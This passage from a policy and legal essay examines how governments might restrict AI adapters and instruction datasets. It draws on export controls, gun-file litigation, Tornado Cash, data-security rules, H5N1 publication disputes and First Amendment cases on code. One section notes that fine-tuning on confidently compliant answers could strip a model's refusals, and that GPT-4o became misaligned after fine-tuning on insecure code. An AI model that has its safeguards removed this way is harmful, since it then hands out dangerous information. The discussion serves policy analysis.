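The United States did propose the control to Wassenaar. But Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). That rule extended the control to January 6, 2023, the last one-year extension ordinarily allowed. After that date, the software would fall into EAR99, the category for unlisted items that seldom need a licence, unless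 BIS gave it a permanent entry or its under secretary decided that a further extension was in the national interest.

The same procedure would let BIS control a class of unpublished adapters quickly, and a delay of a year or two might be worthwhile if the adapters were expensive to remake. But officials would have to define the class. If they listed technical features, as they did in 2020, a developer could avoid the control by changing one. If they described what the adapters help people do, they could repeat the 2015 mistake of covering defenders as well.

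### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns. In May 2013 it posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department told the company to remove the files while officials decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. The department reasoned that posting such data on an open website could be an export, because foreigners could download it.

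Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies had reached file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay. The letter applied only to Defense Distributed and had no effect on anyone who already had the files.

The company sued in 2015. It lost its early attempts to get the restriction suspended, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled. The government agreed to let the company publish, to pay almost $40,000 towards its legal costs, and to pursue a rule change that would remove such files from the ITAR. Several states objected, and on July 31, 2018, the day before the company's announced release date, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government from carrying out the agreement.

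In January 2020 the government issued rules moving most non-military guns and the related files from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. A different judge in Seattle blocked the part about gun files, but an appeals court lifted that order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision.

The move might have ended controls on the files, since the EAR do not normally cover published material. Commerce prevented this with an exception, as it had for encryption in 1996. A file posted online stays under the EAR if it is ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to use in making a gun or its core part, the frame or receiver. It is less clear how much preparation a file can need and still count as "ready", because ordinary software can turn many designs into printer instructions in minutes.

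Small files pose the same problem. A rule that covered only ready-to-use files would apply to adapters but not to instruction datasets, even though training a model on one can take very little time.

### New Jersey's letter and law

States also acted on their own. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws if it kept publishing gun files for residents to use. That November the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The ban covers distribution to anyone in New Jersey except a registered or licensed manufacturer. Delaware passed a similar law in 2021.

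Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the company changed its practice each time. Before the letter, any visitor to its website could download the files. The company took them down by July 31, 2018, and for the next few months mailed them to customers on memory sticks and cards. It put them back online in 2020 with a screening system that turns away people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who do not have a federal firearms licence. New Jersey has no power over most of the internet, but it persuaded a publisher in Texas to check who its customers were, mainly because the publisher could be identified and located and had something to lose.

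The company also challenged the law in court. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case on February 12, 2026, after what *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) describes as years of procedural manoeuvring. The company had argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause, writing for the court, rejected this argument because the law covers only certain kinds of digital model, and whether one of them can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question that a jury can decide.

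This part of the ruling helps legislators who want to define a banned file by what it does, but it may be harder to apply to an adapter. A gun file either describes a working part or does not, whereas an adapter may raise a model's success rate at a harmful task from 40% to 55%, and by a different amount on another base model. A law would probably have to name a test and a score before a jury could decide whether an adapter fits the definition.

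The court held that code does not automatically get constitutional protection, and that the company had said too little about what its files were and how people used them. The company had refused an offer to add those details to its complaint. The court did not decide whether gun files count as speech. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expression to qualify for constitutional protection. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but filed its opposition on November 25 after the justices requested a response, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

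Meanwhile, a loose network of mostly anonymous designers called Deterrence Dispensed took over the work. In 2020 it released files for a semi-automatic gun far more useful than the Liberator, and police in several countries have since seized copies of the gun. Suing Defense Distributed does not stop the network's designers from releasing files.

### Tornado Cash

Even an anonymous designer could in principle be found and ordered to stop. But finding the developers of Tornado Cash was not enough to stop it, because they had given up the power to do so.

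Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Smart contracts are programs that run automatically on Ethereum, a public record of transactions kept by thousands of computers. Normally anyone can trace a payment from one Ethereum address to the next. A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed amount into a shared pool and keeps a secret number. Later, the user proves mathematically from a new address that they hold the secret number for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays out the same amount. In 2020 the developers permanently removed their ability to change or shut down the main pools.

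The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. According to Unlock Blockchain, the Treasury accused the service of facilitating more than $7 billion in illicit transactions, including some for the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. These sanctions block a foreign person's property and forbid Americans to deal in it. The Treasury listed the addresses of Tornado Cash's smart contracts as such property.

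The sanctions worked on everyone who had a reason to obey American law. Cryptocurrency companies refused money that had come through the pools, and the code-hosting site GitHub removed the project's source code. GitHub restored it after the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the code as long as they made no prohibited transactions. Use of the pools fell sharply, but the contracts kept running, and by 2024 North Korean hackers were again using them to launder stolen money.

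Six users of Tornado Cash had sued, and on November 26, 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the unchangeable contracts. The law let the Treasury block "property", and Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* explains that the court took this word in its ordinary sense, as something that can be owned, rather than deferring to the Treasury's broader definition. Nobody can own the contracts, since nobody can control them or exclude others from using them.

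Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, call the decision significant, but it is narrow. It interprets the wording of sanctions laws, which Congress could change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning would not seem to protect the many networks whose operators keep some control. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

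Prosecutors had more success with the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024 for money laundering. In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. These cases may well discourage other programmers from building such a service, but they did not remove the contracts.

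As with Tornado Cash, no order to the maker of a public adapter will stop people using it. The ruling probably matters little for adapters, because a ban on distributing a file, such as New Jersey's, applies whether or not anyone owns the file. An adapter is easier to disrupt in one respect, because somebody must load it into a base model on a particular computer, whereas the Ethereum network runs a smart contract for anyone who pays the fee. If the computer belongs to a cloud company, the company can refuse to run the adapter.

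### Vendors, publishers and files with no controller

Suppose a security company trains an adapter that makes a model very good at finding flaws in software. At first it supplies the adapter to 20 customers under contract. The government can require a licence for each foreign sale, inspect the company's records and punish it for selling to a prohibited buyer. The company knows every customer and would lose money if the adapter leaked, so it has its own reasons to comply.

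If the company instead publishes the adapter on its website, it no longer chooses each recipient. The government can order it to remove the file, or to screen visitors as Defense Distributed does. But screening doesn't control what recipients do with the file afterwards. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reposting the adapter where anyone can get it. With 20 customers, the chance that at least one reposts it is about 2%. With 1,000 screened visitors it is about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The true odds are unknown and would vary with the file, but screening a large audience can at best delay the first public copy.

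Once other people have copies of the adapter, an order to the company changes only what the company does. The government can still pursue people who repost the adapter or use it to commit crimes, but only one at a time and only if it can identify them. The best time to control such a file is therefore while its maker has the only copies, but officials are least likely to know about it then.

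## How governments control dual-use data

Governments can act before a dangerous file spreads by regulating the information itself, so that holders know in advance that they may not pass it on freely. They already do this for personal data that a foreign intelligence service could exploit and for some knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Similar rules could cover some instruction datasets.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

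The broadest American example is the Department of Justice rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect in April 2025. It limits deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to sensitive data about Americans. The department fears that these governments could use the data to blackmail officials, track soldiers or intimidate dissidents. The department's *Data Security Program* (2025), a guide for companies, describes the limits as "effectively export controls".

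The rule covers six kinds of data. In most cases, it applies only when a dataset describes enough people to count as "bulk". Human molecular data has two thresholds, so it takes up two rows in the table.

| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes or parts of them, including genetic test results | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as large-scale measurements of proteins | 1,000 people |
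| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold among them applies. So adding 50 people's genetic test results to 5,000 health records would probably make the whole collection count as bulk data. Two kinds of data have no minimum: locations at listed government sites, and personal data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

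Americans may not sell or license bulk data to people who live in the six countries, or to companies based there or at least half owned from there. Americans who meet security conditions may still hire such people, contract work out to them or take their investment, unless the deal gives access to bulk human molecular data. The rule has no close counterpart to the deemed export, because a Chinese citizen in the United States ordinarily counts as an American under the rule, unless the department has named that person individually or the visit is a way of evading the rule.

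### A dataset of 100 people and a dataset of 101

Suppose an American genetics company wants to train a model to explain test results. It writes one training example per customer, containing that person's results and a doctor's explanation. This rule prohibits the company from selling the dataset to a firm in Shanghai if it covers more than 100 customers. At 2 kilobytes an example, a dataset covering 100 customers takes up 200 kilobytes. Privacy law might still prohibit the sale of a dataset within the limit.

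The company cannot avoid this rule by splitting the file. If it sells 60 examples in March and the other 41 to the same buyer in October, the second sale brings the twelve-month total to 101. It could sell all 101 to a German firm, provided the contract forbids reselling them to the six countries and the company reports any breach within 14 days of learning of it.

The 100-customer threshold is arbitrary, because one more customer makes the file hardly any more dangerous. But the company can count its customers within minutes, while measuring how an adapter changes a model can take thousands of test tasks.

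The thresholds also apply to anonymised and encrypted data, so removing names does not exempt the sale. The department includes such data because, it says, a government with several large datasets can often combine them to identify people.

Anonymising can help with outsourcing, however. For example, an American company may let contractors in the six countries work with bulk health data if it meets the *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It must control who can log in, keep access records for at least a year and refuse connections by default. It must also combine measures such as masking, encryption and anonymisation so that the contractor cannot see identifiable data or decrypt it with commonly available technology.

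The rule mainly restricts commerce. In one of its examples, an American researcher exchanges genetic data with a co-author in one of the six countries, without payment, while they write a paper. The department does not count this as a sale, but it would if a university in that country gave the researcher a grant on condition of receiving the data. The rule also does not cover data that is lawfully available to everyone, such as data in an open repository. A company that posted its 101 examples online for free might break privacy law, but probably not this rule.

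In another example, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, although it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the records. The department treats a subscription for a customer in one of the six countries as a prohibited sale of the data. It would presumably treat an adapter that can reproduce genetic records the same way. BIS has not been as clear about an adapter made from a controlled manual. The department's prohibition would probably not cover an adapter that has learned only general patterns. China's draft export list is stricter, since its tests for models trained on important data do not depend on whether the model can reproduce the data.

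### The H5N1 papers

The Justice Department's rule excludes pathogen data, even when it is part of a human dataset. Rules on pathogens address a different danger, and counting records is of little use in those rules because a single experimental result can be sensitive.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have airways much like ours, so the altered virus might also have spread between people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked Fouchier's team and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka to publish without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce its request, and it withdrew it in March 2012.

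The Dutch government insisted on an export licence, which nobody in Europe had needed before to send a paper to a journal. The American debate had taken the government by surprise, and it saw a licence as its only instrument, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier at first refused to apply because he was convinced that he did not need a licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Science* published the paper in June 2012, some weeks after Kawaoka's study appeared in *Nature*.

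Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. In September 2013 a district court upheld the requirement, which meant that similar Dutch studies would need permits too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. It held that the lower court had had nothing to decide, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. The dispute therefore did not settle whether publishing research can require an export licence.

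The licence let Dutch officials consider the paper before its release, which American export law would not normally have done. But it affected only one of two teams with similar results. It also depended on Fouchier having a known employer and wanting to publish under his own name.

### Genetic material and the files that describe it

Export rules also cover some physical genetic material. The Commerce Control List includes genomes and plasmids (small rings of DNA) that carry certain genes from listed viruses, bacteria and toxins. A gene sequence in a text file is not genetic material, so it needs a licence only if it is unpublished and counts as technology, for instance because someone needs it to produce a listed virus. This distinction matters less now that laboratories can order DNA made to a written sequence.

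The Justice Department dealt with the opposite problem, that a buyer can extract data from physical material. Its rule bans deals that would give the six countries human blood or tissue from which they could derive bulk molecular data. Otherwise a company could ship the samples and let the buyer sequence them. Samples meant solely for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease are exempt.

### Export rules as an obstacle to safety testing

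Controls on knowledge about pathogens also apply to people trying to prevent its misuse. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how they affect AI companies that test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The EAR cover unpublished know-how for producing, for example, Nipah virus or the poison ricin. Many of the specialists who run these tests are foreign. If a Canadian tester in San Francisco reads a model's answer about making ricin, the company may have exported technology to Canada.

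Government permission can take a month or more, while companies want to finish testing in weeks. A company can delay its product, use only American testers and lose foreign expertise, or risk breaking the law. It is also unclear whether American testers can legally do all of the work, because the EAR forbid them to do anything they know may "assist or benefit" the design of biological weapons, and BIS has not confirmed that eliciting dangerous answers from a model for a safety test is allowed.

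The difficulty under the EAR is smaller than it first sounds. Some biological technology can be exported without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports and includes most Western allies. The ITAR, which cover agents modified for military use, do not allow this. Both agencies can grant permission for several years at a time, so a company that plans ahead could avoid much of the delay. The article gives no example of a test that a company gave up. Its best evidence is OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", but OpenAI had an interest in lighter rules.

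The same rules may also do some good by giving developers a reason to test a model before release, since they could be liable if it gives controlled information to foreigners. Bloomfield and his co-authors therefore want to keep the controls but add clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers, with staff screening and records that officials can inspect. The records warrant this care because such a test produces a list of dangerous questions with the model's best answers, which is effectively an instruction dataset.

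### Graded access to biological data

Bloomfield has also worked on a plan to control biological data before AI developers get it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "biosecurity data levels". The idea also appears in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons, at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

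| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Gene sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Only for people with verified identities |
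| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Separate approval for each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would be kept in a trusted research environment, a secure computing service where scientists run their programs on the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already use one, called OpenSAFELY, though not to train large models. Scientists working with level 3 or 4 data could train a model within the environment, but could not take out its raw weights if the training data was highly hazardous. The same rule would presumably apply to an adapter.

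An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would then review the classification within a guaranteed time, and the scientists could appeal. The restrictions would cover only newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

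### Does withholding data make models less capable?

Early evidence suggests that it does, at least for models built for biology. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was then poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Bloomfield and colleagues cite both results without giving figures. A model that scores poorly on such tests might still help somebody design a virus.

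Some members of the same group then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses that its developers had left out. The model got better at predicting human viruses it had not seen, and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. This strengthens the case that the data matters. It also shows that if a developer removes data that remains available elsewhere, a later user can restore some of the ability. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about data still on the web. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data itself, not only what developers choose to train on.

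### Open science, prior publication and inference

Biologists have good reasons to dislike access committees. The US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for people's genetic data, and researchers complain that its committees can take months and sometimes seem arbitrary. Delay matters most early in an outbreak, when nobody yet knows whether it will be serious enough to justify lifting the restrictions. The proposed deadlines and appeals would help. Of the five levels, level 4, which covers a small amount of very sensitive work, is easier to defend than level 1, which covers sequences that virologists exchange all the time.

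Much viral data is already public, which is why the plan covers only new data. This probably limits what the plan can achieve at level 1, since a few more genomes add little to the many that anyone can download. But new laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus may have no public substitute. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report by the US National Academies, found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026).

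The hardest objection is that models may be able to infer what the restricted measurements would show. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn what a virus does, because cells and bodies are too complicated for it to work this out from genes alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses function, and that their scheme would need revising if models can generalise far enough from such data. Restricting measurements would then gain little time, because a model could estimate the results without the experiments. Laboratories abroad could also publish equivalent measurements, so the plan needs other countries with major laboratories to adopt similar rules.

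### Facts, manners of answering and copies

Suppose a laboratory measures how hundreds of mutations help a human virus evade antibodies, and a student rewrites the unpublished results as 1,000 questions and answers. In either format, the data would belong at level 3 or 4, and the EAR might already require a licence to send it abroad. A rule about content has a real chance of working here because the dataset would be expensive to remake and the laboratory knows the few people who hold it.

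A second dataset has 1,000 answers to harmless questions, all written in a confident style that never declines to help. It contains no restricted facts. Yet an open-weight model fine-tuned on it might stop refusing dangerous requests and give whatever information it already has. None of the data rules described here would cover this file, and a rule against its style would also cover ordinary customer-service data. Similarly, GPT-4o became misaligned after it was fine-tuned on insecure code, and the harm did not come from any secret in the examples.

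Many datasets would mix restricted facts with other examples. If ten answers in a thousand contain restricted measurements, the owner can delete those ten and share the rest. This removes the restricted facts but keeps nearly all of the dataset's effect on how a model answers.

An adapter trained on the laboratory's dataset needs as much protection as the dataset. Staff at a trusted research environment can read a table of results before releasing it, but they cannot check an adapter by reading it. The safest course is to keep the adapter inside the environment and let approved researchers query it there.

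All this assumes nobody has released the data. If the student posts the 1,000 answers publicly, the EAR will probably no longer cover them, and people may keep sharing copies even after the original site removes the file. The laboratory can still protect measurements it has not released, including those on newer strains that are not in the posted answers.

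## Whether weights and datasets are protected speech

Rules on data stop people from sharing information, so in the United States they can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether weights count as speech. But courts have been ruling on computer code since the 1990s, and lawyers on both sides argue from those cases. People can read an instruction dataset, so it probably has a stronger claim to protection than an adapter.

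### Permission before publication

A government can punish people after they publish something, or it can prevent them from publishing it. Lawyers call the second approach prior restraint, and American courts presume that it is unconstitutional. A prosecutor has to prove that particular published words broke the law, whereas a censor can suppress words that nobody else has seen, sometimes just by delaying approval.

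In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites that case for the rule that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met this test and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court reviewed the order.

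Requiring a licence before publication is also a prior restraint. Courts allow some licensing schemes, but generally only with safeguards. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. The requirements are looser for a scheme that regulates only when, where and how people speak, regardless of what they say.

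The EAR mostly avoid this problem because nobody needs permission to publish ordinary dual-use technology. The encryption rules of the 1990s did require permission, even to post source code on a website, and three Americans sued the government.

### The encryption and DVD cases

Philip Karn wanted to export a disk containing source code from *Applied Cryptography*. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but found that the government controlled it because of what it could do on a computer, not because of any idea it expressed. The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled against Karn. Under this test, a rule must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the export rules had changed, without deciding the constitutional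 question.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code and, at first, even the paper describing it. He won in a district court and then, by two votes to one, in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) treated the export rules as a system of licensing before publication, and reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code.

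Nearly five months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. Judge Krause, in the New Jersey gun-file case, writes instead that the rehearing was withdrawn because it had become moot. Either way, the opinion binds no court, though judges still cite it.

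Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

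Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. It still upheld the order against Corley, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs and so had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. A court can therefore treat a file as speech and still uphold a rule aimed at what the file does.

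### The dispute over model weights

Rozenshtein argues against a general right to distribute weights. He contends that code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use ordinary language, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one, and that people do not use weights this way, because even an expert cannot read them and their main use is to make a computer produce an output. He borrows a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also regard sharing weights as conduct.

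The argument that weights are not speech because people cannot learn anything by reading them applies to adapters as well as base models. Anyone could memorise the 13 numbers in the smallest TinyLoRA adapter and still learn nothing about mathematics from them. The argument does not apply to most instruction datasets, because people can read the examples, disagree with them and learn from them.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for much stronger protection. Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling reason for a rule and must tailor it narrowly. Paradis distinguishes a model's weights, which are data, from the program that runs them, which is a set of instructions, and argues that a language model's weights represent a large body of speech that people selected with some care. In *Moody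 v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis concludes that a model deserves no less protection than the speech that went into it. Paradis adds that it should not matter that nobody can read the weights, since a digital photograph is also unreadable until a program decodes it.

The comparison with photographs is the weakest step, because decoding a photograph gives back the picture its maker chose, whereas nobody chose the sentences a model produces. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein similarly argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that developers design these models to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither developer nor user believes. Paradis accepts that models are far more abstract than ordinary compressed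 files but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive.

For adapters, Paradis's argument depends on how the file was made. A team that trains an adapter on a thousand hand-picked examples makes more deliberate choices than one that trains a base model on trillions of tokens. An adapter that Doc-to-LoRA makes from a single text is even closer to an encoded document. But the 13-number adapter was trained by rewarding correct answers to math problems, so it has hardly any body of speech to represent.

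The argument applies more directly to a dataset than to weights, because nobody has to show that the selection of examples is still present after training converts it into numbers. The *s1* team chose its thousand examples from 59,029, so the dataset looks like a curated compilation even though Gemini wrote the answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, counts the selection of training data as protected editorial control. Barthold also relies on Americans' right to receive ideas whatever their source, which would support protecting a dataset with no human author.

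Mark and Scher take a position between these. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with each other, but not the weights. They liken weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection, which is a slight overstatement. On their view, the government could restrict an adapter but would struggle to restrict the research paper and training script that explain how to make one. If the training examples are also public, anyone with a graphics card can remake the adapter. Their reasoning would probably also protect a dataset that researchers read and discuss.

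Banning an adapter can restrict what its users say, even if the adapter itself is not speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not justify banning a video game on the grounds that nobody reads its object code. A ban on adapters that help a model write political satire would be flawed for the same reason, because it would restrict expression.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is challenging a Minnesota law that forbids website operators and software developers to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not show them. The company argues that the law, which took effect in August 2026, is too broad and restricts speech based on its content, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. It faces penalties of $500,000 per violation. A district judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had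 waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The hold does not settle whether the law is constitutional. An adapter made to produce such pictures would raise the same dispute, because the law depends on what the pictures show.

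### How much readability helps a dataset

Readability is only one consideration in the most recent appellate test for code. Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores because some code has a purely functional use and a score does not. Anyone claiming protection must show that the code communicates ideas in the particular use that the law restricts. The table applies the five factors Krause listed to a typical adapter and a typical dataset.

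| What a court examines | Adapter | Instruction dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Numbers that nobody can read | Ordinary text |
| How people use it | They load it into a model | They train a model on it, and some also read or edit it |
| Who communicates with whom | A person with a machine | A person with a machine, and sometimes with other people |
| Purpose | To change how a model behaves | Usually the same, but sometimes also to teach or persuade readers |
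| What it communicates | Nothing until a model runs with it | Whatever the examples say |

The dataset has a stronger claim to speech protection than the weights on every row, though not always by much. For example, if a company trains a model on a million machine-written examples that no employee has read, its use of the text is close to purely functional. And people can read a dataset of number sequences only in the sense that they recognise the digits.

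Krause also drew on an earlier case in which readers who fell ill after relying on a book about mushrooms sued its publisher. The court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a defective product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass because pilots use them as tools. By that reasoning, most datasets resemble the book, while most adapters resemble the charts.

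Datasets of plain records may also have some protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted sales of pharmacy records for marketing, and remarked that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause reads the case narrowly, because the Court objected that Vermont had tried to suppress a message the state disliked.

This protection complicates the most practical way to control a dangerous dataset, which is to define the facts it may not contain. A rule that depends on what a text says normally has to pass strict scrutiny. A narrow rule on unpublished measurements that show how to make a virus spread more easily might pass, since preventing a pandemic is a compelling purpose. A rule on the opinions or values that a dataset teaches would be much harder to defend. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, raises the same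 objection to regulating what developers put in the documents that set out a model's values.

By contrast, a rule against adapters that raise a model's success at breaking into computers concerns what the adapters do, so it would probably have to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The smaller and more harmless-looking file can therefore be harder to ban, because a dataset of a thousand readable answers may have more constitutional protection than the base model that someone trains on it.

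### Unlawful content and help with crime

Some readable material is not protected speech. Child sexual abuse images are the clearest example, and careful curation does not protect a dataset that contains them.

Instructions for committing crimes are a harder case, and whether they are protected often depends on intent. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant the book to help criminals. Federal law similarly makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson for use in a violent crime or knows that the student plans one.

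A dataset of 1,000 answers about ransomware could be protected or unprotected depending on who shares it and why. If its maker offers it to extortionists with advice on choosing victims, a prosecutor can cite both the text and the purpose. The exception for speech that aids crime probably does not apply if a security laboratory posts the same file so that others can train a model to recognise attacks. A law that banned the file regardless of who posted it would have to pass strict scrutiny.

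Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think the most hazardous abilities, such as helping to cause mass casualties, would almost certainly fall within the exceptions for speech that is part of a crime or that materially assists foreign terrorists. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that openly releasing a dangerous model would also give such groups resources they lack.

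*Holder* would be much more useful against someone who fine-tuned a model at a terrorist group's request than against someone who posted a dataset for everyone. The case concerned help that people wanted to give to particular groups, and the Court said that the ban on material support did not cover independent advocacy. Someone who posts a dataset publicly is not working with a terrorist group, even if one later downloads it.

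The government may not need any of these exceptions to ban a harmful adapter. Krause noted that laws against distributing ransomware do not violate the First Amendment merely because programmers wrote it. An adapter that does little more than make a model write ransomware seems close to that example. An adapter for finding software flaws is further from it, because defenders also use its results and may want to publish them.

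### Safeguards in a licensing scheme

Vagle proposes that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because a scheme that already had the four traditional safeguards would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that some adapters were speech. For an adapter, the government might publish a test and a passing score, decide within 30 days, and have to defend a refusal before a judge. The same safeguards are closer to necessary for a dataset, and they may still not be enough if officials select files by what the text says.

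Current American practice falls well short of this. BIS can impose a licence requirement by private letter with immediate effect, as it did with Fable, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework for what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, and it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Without published standards, a developer cannot easily show that a file complies.

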